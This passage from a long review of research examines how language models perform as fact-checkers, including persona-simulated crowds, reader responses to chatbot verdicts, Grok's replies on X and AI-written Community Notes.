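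The measures also work differently for true-or-false verdicts. If two models are both wrong about a claim, they must have given the same answer, so the measure used by Kim and colleagues would always be 100%. CAPA becomes the same as error consistency if it uses only the models' chosen answers.

Shared errors limit what users gain from asking several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting did not reveal which one. If the models' errors had been unrelated, the vote would probably have been more accurate than any single model.

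*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar overlap in forecasting errors. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, and removing questions whose answers the models might have learned in training did not lower it. The paper contrasts this with correlations of 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters, but it took that range from earlier research. Any group of sensible forecasters will also err in the same direction when something unlikely happens, so shared training accounts for only part of the 0.77.

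### Which differences are faults, and which should grow with size

Overall agreement with the public doesn't show whether a model differs because it is more accurate or because it makes unusual mistakes. Suppose the public is right on 70 of 100 true-or-false claims, and two models each disagree with it on 30. The first model is right and the public wrong on 15 of those 30, so the model is 70% accurate overall. The second model is right and the public wrong on 27 of them, so it is 94% accurate.

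The causes also differ in how they should change as models get larger.

| Cause | When the difference is a fault | Expected change with size |
|---|---|---|
| Greater knowledge | Never, if the aim is accuracy | Grows |
| Source reputation | When it is out of date or says little about the claim | Grows, as larger models learn about more outlets |
| Irrelevant wording | Always | Should shrink if better evidence replaces it |
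| Political lean | When it changes verdicts on equally sound claims or sources | Uncertain |
| Caution and agreeableness | When the model withholds a well-supported verdict or adopts a user's error | Depends mostly on training |
| Training cutoff | When the model gives a confident verdict without the facts | None, for models with the same cutoff |
| Shared training data | When users take repeated errors for independent confirmation | Grows as the more random errors disappear |
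| No personal history | When the model has to stand in for the public | None |

The evidence on size is incomplete and does not always match these expectations. Fulay and colleagues found that the political lean of their reward models usually increased with size, but their largest model had only 6.9 billion parameters. In *Unequal Verdicts*, the model that changed the most verdicts was a very small one, Llama-3.2 3B. But two models with 14 billion parameters differed widely when the implied gender changed. Qwen-3 changed as few as 5.8% of its verdicts, while Phi-4 changed more than 14%.

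The effect of knowledge can be hard to measure. When Peng and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen2.5 on passages that contradicted a single fact the model knew, the 3B version flagged 73%, the 7B version 14%, the 14B version 69% and the 72B version 57%. Knowledge is unlikely to rise and fall like this within one model family, so the models probably differed in how readily they called any passage misinformation. The researchers would have needed to include true passages to measure that.

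## Whether models can be made to judge like particular people

A single model's answers vary less than people's, so some researchers try to make one model answer the way many different people would. They use persona prompting, telling the model to answer as a person with stated traits such as age, education and politics. Many such personas judging the same claims form a simulated crowd.

### Imitating real crowd workers

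La Barbera and colleagues had 600 real workers to imitate, 200 from each of their three sets of PolitiFact judgments. They took the same steps for each worker:

1. They built a profile from the worker's questionnaire: age, education, income, party, political ideology, and views on the environment and the US border.
2. They gave a model the profile, told it to answer as that person, and showed it the six statements the worker had judged.
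3. The model returned a label for each statement and an explanation in the person's voice.
4. The researchers reduced both sets of labels to true or false and compared them.

This comparison measures whether the model's answer matches the worker's, regardless of PolitiFact's verdict. One 2022 statement, which PolitiFact rated Mostly False, was that texting while driving causes nearly 25% of car accidents. If a worker believed it and the model imitating that worker also answered "true", the imitation succeeded.

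The researchers tested six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and nine prompts. The simplest prompt only told the model to act as the person. Another, called Internal Monologue, asked for the person's private reasoning first. Others presented the task as a moral dilemma, asked for empathy with the person, or described a study session in which the person thinks aloud. The workers could search the web, while the models apparently judged without looking anything up.

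The best average agreement was about 0.62 to 0.63, or a little under four of a worker's six statements. Mistral-Small and Llama 3.1 70B reached this level with the Internal Monologue prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B did so with the plainest prompt. The prompt's wording mattered a great deal, and Mistral-Small's agreement fell to 0.40 with the empathy prompt.

An agreement of 0.62 is higher than it looks, because the workers often disagreed with each other. Their alpha was only about 0.1, which implies that two workers agreed on true or false roughly 55–58% of the time. But a model could do better than that without profiles by giving every persona the most popular answer to each statement. It might do well even by giving the same answer to every statement. If workers called 61% of statements true, a model that always answered "true" would score 0.61 and one that always answered "false" would score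 0.39, which are close to the highest and lowest averages in the study. The models' answers did vary, so fixed answers cannot explain all the results. However, the paper gives agreement only for models with profiles, so it doesn't show that the profiles helped.

La Barbera and colleagues also measured the direction of bias, which is positive when the model is more inclined than the worker to answer "true". For many models the bias was close to zero on average, though Mistral 7B leaned slightly towards "true". A model with zero bias can still imitate a worker poorly. For example, if a worker calls the first four of six statements true and the model calls the last four true, the bias is zero, but they agree on only two.

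Profiles usually made the models less accurate. On the 2022 statements, Llama 3.1 70B was right 72% of the time without a profile and 58% with one, averaged over the nine prompts. The human crowd was right on 82%, so the profiles moved the model's accuracy further from that of the people it was imitating.

The paper concludes that no simulated crowd was more accurate than the human one, which is true of the averages over all nine prompts. But it also reports how many statements some of the simulated crowds judged correctly, without naming the prompt. On the 2020 six-level set, two of these crowds did better than the human crowd, which was right on 74 of 120 statements. Mistral-Small was right on 82 and Llama 3.1 70B on 81.

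### Ten copies of one judge

Ten judges saw each statement. La Barbera and colleagues call the verdict consistent if all ten gave the same answer. The table shows how many of the 120 statements in each set had a consistent verdict.

| Judges | 2022 set: all ten agreed | Of these, wrong | 2020 six-level set: all ten agreed | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human crowd | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 4 | 91 | 38 |
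| Mistral-Small | 55 | 10 | 67 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66 | 15 | 79 | 27 |
| Mistral 7B | 104 | 50 | 98 | 48 |

A crowd is useful because its members make different mistakes. Suppose eleven people each judge claims correctly 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated. Their majority verdict will be right about 75% of the time. If all eleven always give the same answer, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, so asking more than one of them adds nothing.

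When judges are nearly identical, the information in a split vote is also lost. Among people, a six-to-four vote is a sign that a claim is difficult or ambiguous. In these two sets, people were never wrong when all ten agreed, though this happened only ten times. Mistral 7B's ten simulated workers agreed on most statements and were wrong on nearly half of those, so their agreement is little evidence that a verdict is right.

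Alpha shows the same uniformity. It averaged 0.11 among the real workers across the three sets, and it was higher among the simulated workers in 50 of the 54 combinations of model and prompt. In six combinations it was 1.00, meaning that changing the profile hardly ever changed the answer. The few low values may not reflect humanlike variety, because random changes also lower alpha.

The two 2020 sets cover the same statements but different workers, and the models scored almost the same on both. La Barbera and colleagues take this as a sign that profiles have little effect. This evidence is weak because two groups of 200 workers from similar sources would probably produce similar averages even if each profile mattered. A better test would be to give the same model another worker's profile and check whether agreement falls.

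### A simulated crowd that beat the human one

Costabile and colleagues gave their simulated workers evidence and got much more accurate results. They created 50 "generative agents", each a model with a profile and a sequence of tasks, and had ten agents judge each of 70 statements from the same 2022 set. The profiles were more detailed than in the previous experiment and included gender, ethnicity, country of birth, languages and employment.

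Each agent chose one web page from a list that the human workers had drawn up. It then received a summary of that page, written by GPT-4o, and filled in the human workers' questionnaire. The agent rated truthfulness on PolitiFact's six-level scale and also rated seven other qualities, such as precision and completeness.

| Crowd | Right on true or false (of 70) | Exact PolitiFact rating (of 70) | Average accuracy of one member | Alpha within the crowd (true or false) |
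|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B agents | 67 | 41 | 93% | 0.88 |
| Gemma 2 9B agents | 62 | 33 | 88% | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B agents | 63 | 30 | 88% | 0.85 |
| People | 62 | 33 | 72% | 0.15 |

(The averages for one member come from the paper's separate figures for men and women.)

Costabile and colleagues conclude that crowds of agents outperform crowds of people. On the combined verdicts, only the Llama agents had a clear lead, and they led by five statements. Individual agents had a much larger advantage over individual people. Combining ten people's answers raised accuracy from 72% to 89%, while combining ten Llama agents' answers raised it only from 93% to 96%.

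The comparison also favoured the agents, because people had found the web pages for them and GPT-4o, a much more capable model, had picked out the relevant facts. To find out whether the agents judge evidence better than people do, researchers would have to give people the same summaries.

The agents imitated real workers poorly. Real workers' accuracy differed significantly by age and gender, but the agents' did not differ significantly by any trait. One Llama agent, given the profile of someone who had not finished high school, got all 14 of its statements right. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it told agents to contribute "thoughtfully and objectively", which conflicts with copying the prejudices or gaps in knowledge of the people they were imitating. Costabile and colleagues recognise that the agents failed to reproduce human variety, but see this as a possible strength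 for fact-checking.

### Believing, sharing and social ties

A simulated public should also reproduce the relationships between people's answers, such as how closely believing a claim goes with sharing it. Choi and colleagues tested this with three surveys: 486 Americans on health, 377 Americans on climate change, and 708 South Koreans on pandemic politics. Respondents said whether they believed each of three to five false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and whether they would share it.

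The profiles included a person's demographics, political leaning and, in two of the surveys, trust in science. They also described the person's social network: whom they talk to, how close they are to each contact, and which contacts know one another. The models included GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered the questions about belief and sharing in separate requests, so it could not copy its first answer.

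| Survey | Correlation of belief and sharing: people | Simulated | Differences in belief explained by profile: people | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.61 | 0.93 | 7% | 83% |
| Climate change | 0.42 | 0.96 | 10% | 76% |
| Pandemic politics | 0.34 | 0.75 | 23% | 74% |

People often believe a claim without wanting to pass it on. In the climate survey, 59% agreed with a false message about the Paris climate treaty, but only 24% said they were likely to share it. The simulated responses barely distinguished believing from sharing.

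They were also far too predictable. The last two columns show how much of the variation in belief a statistical model could predict from the profiles. Among people it was at most a quarter, because people with similar profiles often believe different things. The contrast is partly due to the method, because Choi and colleagues compared single answers from people with the average answer of 13 model set-ups for each profile, and averaging removes random variation.

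Simulated respondents also differed from real ones in a way that averaging is less likely to explain. Both attitudes and social networks helped to predict what real respondents believed and shared. For simulated respondents, nearly all the predictive power came from attitudes and habits, and leaving out the network information made almost no difference. Choi and colleagues suggest that a model learns from its training text that, say, distrust of science goes with believing misinformation, while the influence of friends is harder to learn from text. Their searches of one open model's training data fit this explanation but don't prove it.

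The simulated answers matched individuals' own answers only weakly. With the standard prompt, the rank correlation between the averaged simulated answers and people's own ranged from 0.02 for sharing political claims to 0.32 for believing them.

### Personality

Prompting models with personality profiles produces a similar exaggeration. In *Evaluating the Simulation of Human Personality-Driven Susceptibility to Misinformation with LLMs*, Pratelli and Petrocchi (2025) simulated 336 Americans by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each person's answers to a 30-item personality test, but not their age, education or politics. The models then rated the accuracy of 24 headlines from early 2020, half of them true, which the people had also rated.

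The researchers measured discernment as the average rating of true headlines minus the average rating of false ones. The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with discernment, using one of the four GPT-4o set-ups.

| Trait | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Agreeableness | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.06 | 0.45 |
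| Negative emotionality | −0.02 | −0.59 |

GPT-4o got the direction right for the first three traits. It also linked discernment to the other two, although neither correlated significantly with it among people. The model seems to have treated every socially desirable trait as a sign of good judgment. Pratelli and Petrocchi point to earlier research in which language models favoured desirable traits.

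GPT-4o's correlations are higher mainly because its answers contain less unexplained variation. When the researchers analysed all five traits together, a one-point rise in open-mindedness went with a 0.24-point rise in discernment among people but only a 0.14-point rise for GPT-4o. For agreeableness, the rise was 0.09 points among people and 0.11 for GPT-4o. In the same analysis, more extraverted people were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but GPT-4o's answers did not show this effect.

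The paper reports a similarity of 0.87 to 0.94 between people and most of the model set-ups. That measure covers only the three traits that mattered among people. It compares the pattern of correlations but not their size, so a model with correlations three times too large could still get a perfect score.

### Adding more information about a person

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested models given longer profiles. Each model, called a "digital twin", was given one real person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including whether they would share misinformation.

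| What the model knew about the person | Closeness to the person's answer (1 is perfect) | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The extra answers helped the twins rank people slightly better but did not bring the twins' answers closer to each person's. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In studies with factual questions, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge. This is a particular problem for misinformation research, because a model that has learned that a rumour is false must answer as if it had not when it imitates someone who doesn't know.

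Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem. People are also hard to predict by any method. A conventional statistical program trained on 650 real answers to the same question still reached a correlation below 0.29.

Some reported results for digital twins look much better. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), twins built from the same data were tested earlier and matched people's answers about 88% as well as people matched their own answers when asked the same questions twice. But that test measured how close the twins' answers were to the people's, and even random answers score well on that measure.

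The kind of information a model is given about a person may matter more than the amount. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after they read online comments. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted each person's final opinion. Demographic and personality profiles had no consistent effect. Including the person's actual starting opinion did help, and all six models failed without it. Even with it, the models' simulated opinions changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts. The study covered opinions rather than judgments of misinformation, but it suggests that a person's earlier judgments of similar claims would be more useful in a profile than their age or income.

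Another approach is to learn from real workers how much people's answers vary. *CrowdLLM* (2025) combines a language model with a second model trained on workers' answers, and it reproduced the spread of human answers better than profiles alone did. The tasks were rating offensiveness and question difficulty, so it is unclear whether this would work for truthfulness judgments. The approach also requires the human data that many researchers hope to avoid collecting.

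### What different research uses require

A simulated crowd can be more accurate than people and still be a poor stand-in for them, as the Llama agents in Costabile and colleagues' experiment were. Whether accuracy or similarity to people matters depends on what the researcher wants to learn.

| Research use | What the simulated crowd must get right |
|---|---|
| Labelling a large set of claims | The correct verdicts |
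| Estimating how many people believe a rumour | The public's average, including its mistakes |
| Finding out which claims divide people | The spread of answers to each claim |
| Comparing groups, such as older and younger readers | The size of the differences between groups |
| Modelling how a rumour spreads | The link between belief and sharing, and the influence of friends |
| Testing a warning label or a rewritten headline | How much people's answers change |

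Only the first use depends on accuracy alone, and it doesn't require personas. In La Barbera and colleagues' experiment, personas usually made the labels worse.

Success at one of these uses is weak evidence of success at another. A model could correctly estimate that 40% of people believe a rumour but be wrong about which people do. That would be good enough for estimating public opinion but not for deciding who should see a correction. Similarly, a simulation in which everyone shares only what they believe would probably exaggerate how much a fact-check reduces sharing, because it leaves out people who share for amusement or to show loyalty to a group.

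Tests of remedies need particular care, because a model that matches people's starting attitudes can still mispredict their reactions. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a language model replaced emotive words in opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal US news channel. Real and simulated conservatives then rated how trustworthy the headlines were. The models simulating conservatives overestimated how much the rewriting would help.

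## What the gap means for using models as fact-checkers

### When false posts are rare

In the invented example from the section on measurement, the people and the model were each right 70% of the time, and half of the claims they judged were false. If a platform checked everything its users posted, a much smaller share would be false. Suppose 500 of 10,000 posts are false, and the people and the model keep their earlier error rates.

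| Judge (invented figures) | False posts flagged (of 500) | True posts flagged (of 9,500) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | 1,900 | 14% |
| Model | 480 | 5,320 | 8% |
| Model with the people's threshold | 345 | 1,330 | 21% |
| Model that flags only 1% of true posts | 117 | 95 | 55% |

The model catches 180 more false posts than people do, but 92% of the posts it flags are true. Its accuracy drops to 47%, while people's rises to 79%, because nearly all posts in the feed are now true and the model rejects more than half of them.

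Changing the model's threshold for flagging posts helps a great deal. At the threshold people use, the model finds more false posts than they do and wrongly flags fewer true ones. At a much stricter threshold, most of its flags are correct, but it catches only 117 of the 500 false posts. It would catch about 4 if apparent support varied only 0.6 times as much among false posts as among true ones, so a platform would have to measure this variation on its own posts.

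Letting a model answer "not sure" can make it look better than it is. Suppose the model answers "false" only at the strict threshold, answers "true" as often as it did originally, and is otherwise unsure. It gives a verdict on 4,412 posts and is right on 97% of them. But 363 of the 500 false posts are among the 5,588 it is unsure about. False posts make up 6.5% of that group, only slightly more than their 5% share of the whole feed.

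Chatbots on X check a different mix of true and false posts, because users choose which posts to ask about. In Wack and Warren's sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026, Grok rated 51.4% of the posts that got a clear verdict as true. That figure depends on Grok's own verdicts, though a Perplexity model's verdicts matched about four in five of them in a smaller sample. If half of the posts being checked are false, 63% of the invented model's flags are correct instead of 8%. A good result on posts that users already doubt is therefore weak evidence of how a model would perform on a whole feed.

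X's engineers deal with rare falsehoods through Community Notes, where volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have been able to write notes too. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how these programs receive posts. Its authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI.

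The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day, each with several requests for a note. The largest has about 24,000, including posts that a single user has questioned. It is 57 times as large but contains only three times as many posts that get a helpful note from a person, so these posts are about 19 times rarer there. X's main AI writer, the Community Writer, discards 83% of the largest feed before drafting anything, including about a quarter of the posts that got a helpful human note. It then applies stricter quality thresholds than it does to the smaller feeds. Over four weeks in June 2026, it received 682,889 posts from the largest feed and submitted notes on 8,981 of them. Raters found a note helpful on 946 of those.

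### What readers do with a model's verdict

An accurate verdict may not help the people who read it. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested this with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines, half of them true. They preregistered their predictions and analysis plan for the main part of the experiment. Some participants saw only the headlines. Others also saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, could choose whether to see it, or saw fact-checks written by people. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

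The assessments came from GPT-3.5, which is now more than three years old and had no web search. It labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and the other two as uncertain. It labeled only three of the 20 true headlines as true, four as false and 13 as uncertain.

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment as the share of true headlines a person believed minus the share of false ones. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who always saw ChatGPT's assessments than among people who saw only headlines, a difference that could be due to chance. Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points, almost entirely by increasing belief in true headlines. These readers mainly needed confirmation of true news, so ChatGPT's skill at identifying false headlines was of little use to them.

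The human fact-checks set a high standard, since each opened with the correct verdict and described the publisher's reputation. The researchers added the human fact-check group a year later, at reviewers' request, so comparisons with it are less clean than the one between ChatGPT and no fact-check.

Some of ChatGPT's assessments made people's beliefs less accurate. Belief fell by 13 points for the four true headlines that it called false, and rose by 9 points for the two false headlines it was unsure about. People who chose to see the assessments were also more likely to believe false headlines than people who declined, even when ChatGPT had correctly called the headlines false. But these two groups were not randomly assigned, and people may have asked for an assessment because they already believed the headline.

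Later experiments with newer models have found clearer benefits. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information…*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans question chatbots about political headlines. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1 with live web search and had instructions to cite fact-checking sites where possible. The chatbots correctly judged 85–91% of the false headlines and 80–91% of the true ones. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. In the first study they used one left-leaning and one right-leaning chatbot, and in the second they chose between the two.

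| Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust in true headlines (first study, second study) | Change in trust in false headlines (first study, second study) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96, −1.02 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

When a headline was true, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a correct one raised it. The chatbot's political leaning made little difference. Unlike the 2023 experiment, this study measured trust instead of belief and had no separate group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so it was not a direct replication. Many of the headlines came from fact-checking sites, so the chatbots could often find a published verdict.

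In a preregistered experiment in *@Grok Is This True?*, fact-checks from models made the beliefs of 1,592 Americans more accurate, with effects about as large as those in studies of professional fact-checks. When participants knew which model had written the answer, their party affected their response to Grok but not to Perplexity. Knowing that AI is involved does not seem to cancel the benefit. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, found in three experiments with 3,978 people that fact-checks still improved discernment when readers knew of AI's role. The disappointing result from 2023 therefore probably came more from GPT-3.5's failure to confirm true headlines than from a general distrust of AI.

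### Whether a human reviewer catches the model's mistakes

Many organisations would have a person approve a model's verdict before anyone else sees it. This improves accuracy only if the reviewer can tell when the model is wrong. In *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) asked crowd workers to judge statements with and without a model's labels and explanations. Workers who saw the model's output tended to overrate truthfulness, and wrong labels misled them. However, they reported less confidence when relying on the model led them to make mistakes. An organisation could therefore send a reviewer's low-confidence answers to a second reviewer.

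People can also reject a model's correct judgments. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 373 people read accounts of personal experiences, such as a car accident, with verdicts from a fictitious AI lie detector. Participants learned that the detector was either 54% or 89% accurate. They followed the more accurate detector more closely, but they departed more from confident verdicts, especially those that accused the writer of lying. Their involvement either worsened the results or did not improve them.

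Part of this effect may come from the scoring scale, because the detector's scores ran from −50 to 50 and an extreme score leaves more room to move away from it. Loconte and colleagues also point to people's overconfidence in their ability to spot lies and to the social consequences of accusing someone. Those consequences are probably milder for a reviewer who rejects an anonymous rumour, so the result may apply only partly to fact-checking.

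The order in which people and models judge can also matter. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared two arrangements on ten datasets, including judgments of news headlines, medical images and hotel reviews. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the model's verdict before deciding. In the other, a person and the model judge separately, and a second person who has not seen the model's verdict decides when they disagree. If all three are right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the second arrangement is right 78% of the time.

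Having a person and the model judge separately, with a second person breaking ties, was more accurate in every set than showing a person the model's advice, by an average of 4.5 points. When the model was right and the person initially disagreed, people who saw its advice adopted its verdict only 34% of the time, while the independent tiebreaker agreed with it 71% of the time. When the model was wrong and the person initially disagreed, the tiebreaker rejected its verdict 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw its advice. Separate judging was still more accurate overall because the models were right on 77% of cases. With a model that is often wrong, for instance about breaking news, the advantage could disappear. The method also needs a second person for 22–49% of cases.

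### Grok's verdicts on X

Grok's answers appear in public without an editor checking them. The first version of *@Grok Is This True?* reported that Grok's agreement with professional fact-checkers was 9.5 points lower than their agreement with one another. In an updated version covering 188 posts, which Wack and Warren cite, the gap is only 1.4 points. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. But because the professionals disagreed about four times in ten, a model can agree with them as often as they agree with each other and still be wrong fairly often.

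The answer a user gets also depends on which bot they ask. On posts that both Grok and Perplexity rated, the two bots agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other false.

Grok's main advantages are speed and coverage. In Wack and Warren's sample, it typically replied in 59 seconds. Only 3.3% of the questioned posts had a displayed Community Note, and half of those notes appeared more than 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Grok also confirms true posts, which other systems seldom do. X does not display notes that call a post accurate, even if raters find them helpful, and only 8% of the verdicts in a collection from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". If readers mainly need confirmation of true news, as in the experiment with GPT-3.5, chatbots could fill this gap. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, and readers would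 find the answers easier to check if more of them did.

Results are weakest for new events, especially wars. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the start of that conflict and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the Middle East conflict of 2026, Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated material. At other times it answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers, so it could answer quickly only because people had already done the work.

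Chatbots can do well on new events once reliable reports exist. Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford, describes a February 2026 audit in which six chatbots answered 2,100 questions about same-day news. Many were right on more than 90% of multiple-choice questions, though they did worse in Hindi. Accuracy fell sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. This is a serious weakness in a fact-checker, because people who ask about a rumour often repeat its mistakes in the question.

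### AI-written Community Notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and models should write notes but that only people should rate them, so that people still decide which notes are shown. X's Community Notes now works this way.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It declined to write about 29% of the posts it received because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and about another 7% for lack of evidence. They compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all gave the AI notes better ratings on average than the human notes. The difference was about 10 points among centrists and smaller towards the political extremes.

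Only 13% of the AI notes were rated helpful enough to be displayed, compared with 18% of the human notes. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes came later and received fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

The ratings measure whether people found a note helpful, and the study did not compare the notes with professional verdicts. The closest evidence on accuracy is the reasons raters gave for criticising notes. They marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often, in 24% and 23% of critical ratings, but called AI notes unnecessary more often, in 37% compared with 26%. Many of the AI notes they called unnecessary corrected jokes, satire or personal opinions that the model had taken literally. Models misread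 the sarcastic post in the experiment by Wojtczak and colleagues in a similar way.

In *GITSEARCH* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026), human evaluators showed an even stronger preference for AI notes, choosing the system's notes over helpful human notes in 69% of comparisons. But every post in that test already had a helpful human note, so the result doesn't show whether the system would refrain from adding a note to a post that doesn't need one, such as a joke.

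Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Beyond the Crowd* that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. They checked health notes for relevance, accuracy and helpfulness, and only 73% of the human-written notes that raters had found helpful passed. Most of the models they tested wrote notes that passed more often than human ones. However, AI models did the checking, so they may have favoured notes written in a style like their own.

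AI programs already write many of the notes that X's users see on posts. In June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful. On 42% of posts with a helpful note, only AI programs had proposed notes, and on 30% only people had. X would therefore lose many corrections if it relied on either group alone.

The system still needs enough volunteers to rate the notes. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou on the three months after Grok's launch on X. The numbers of contributors, new notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the levels expected from earlier trends. Convenient AI answers may therefore weaken the human review that AI-written notes depend on.

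### One mistake in many answers

When one model answers millions of people, it can give them all the same wrong answer. Suppose 1,000 people want to know whether a post is true. If they judge it separately and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, about 200 of them will be wrong. The other 800 can object, and the disagreement shows everyone that the matter is uncertain. Suppose instead that they all ask one model that is wrong on 5% of posts and gives everyone the same answer. On average it misleads only 50 people per post, a quarter as many. But on one post in 20 it misleads all 1,000, and comparing answers won't reveal the mistake.

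In the experiment by He and colleagues, chatbots gave different users highly consistent verdicts on the same headline. This consistency is an advantage when the verdict is right, and it makes mistakes easier to study and correct. A developer who finds an error may be able to fix it for everyone, while scattered human errors need many separate corrections. However, human errors are not always scattered, since a popular rumour can mislead thousands of people in the same way.

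Grok's public replies may spread less widely than their number suggests. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Asking Grok* that the replies typically reached small audiences. A small audience limits the harm from each wrong answer, but it also makes a repeated mistake harder for outsiders to spot, because the mistake appears in many separate conversations.

A model's mistakes can also enter the systems meant to catch them. In the study by Li and Bakker, 2.6% of human-written notes cited Grok as a source. The Community Writer uses Grok models both to draft notes and to reject weak drafts, so a mistake these models share could pass both stages. Human raters provide a separate check only if they look at the evidence themselves instead of asking Grok.

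### Four roles for a model

The same model can be good enough for one job in fact-checking and unsafe in another. The table compares four roles.

| Role | Match that matters | Most costly error | Test before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting claims for human review | Ranking false claims above true ones | Passing over a harmful falsehood | Run it on an unfiltered feed, and have people check a random sample of what it passed over |
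| Matching claims to existing fact-checks | The professionals' verdict on the same claim | Attaching an old verdict to a different claim | Include claims that nobody has checked, and near-matches with a different date, place or number |
| Drafting for a human editor | Facts and sources that hold up | A fluent mistake that the editor approves | Plant errors in drafts and count how many editors catch |
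| Giving the final verdict | The facts themselves | A confident wrong answer that readers accept | Use new claims, both true and false, and then measure readers' beliefs |

A model that sorts posts for human review doesn't need to predict PolitiFact's exact rating. It can also wrongly flag many true posts, because a person will check them, but staff time limits how many. At ten minutes per post, the hypothetical model's 5,800 flags would take about 970 hours to review, and its 1,675 flags at the people's threshold would take about 280. The useful measure is how many serious falsehoods the model finds within the time available. Users' questions can also help staff choose which posts to check. Indicator tracks the posts that attract the most "is this true" requests to Grok and treats a large number as a sign that a post deserves attention, whatever Grok answers.

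The evidence for using models is strongest for matching claims to published fact-checks. The experiments with curated retrieval showed that several models can reliably report a published verdict when software finds the right article, but they often give a rating even when it doesn't. A verdict can also go out of date. If a governor repeated the Florida claim today, PolitiFact's 2014 rating could be wrong even if the wording were identical.

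A model that drafts can save an editor much of the searching and writing. Given what Berger and colleagues found about independent judgments, the editor should ideally form a view of the claim before reading the draft. Drafting is also the only one of these roles in which ordinary people's judgment matters directly. A Community Note has to satisfy raters with different politics, and a correction is useless if readers can see that the post was a joke. The model therefore has to predict what readers will misunderstand, which is different from making the same mistakes.

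A model's most demanding role is giving the final verdict, because no one catches a mistake before readers see it. A test for this role should repeat each question on several days, in several wordings and in every language the service offers. It should also count unsupported verdicts separately from unsure answers. An unsure answer is safer than a wrong one only if readers understand it as unsure. Such answers increased belief in false headlines in the 2023 experiment and reduced trust in true ones in one of the two 2026 studies. A platform would therefore need to test the wording of "not sure" on readers as carefully as it tests the model's verdicts.
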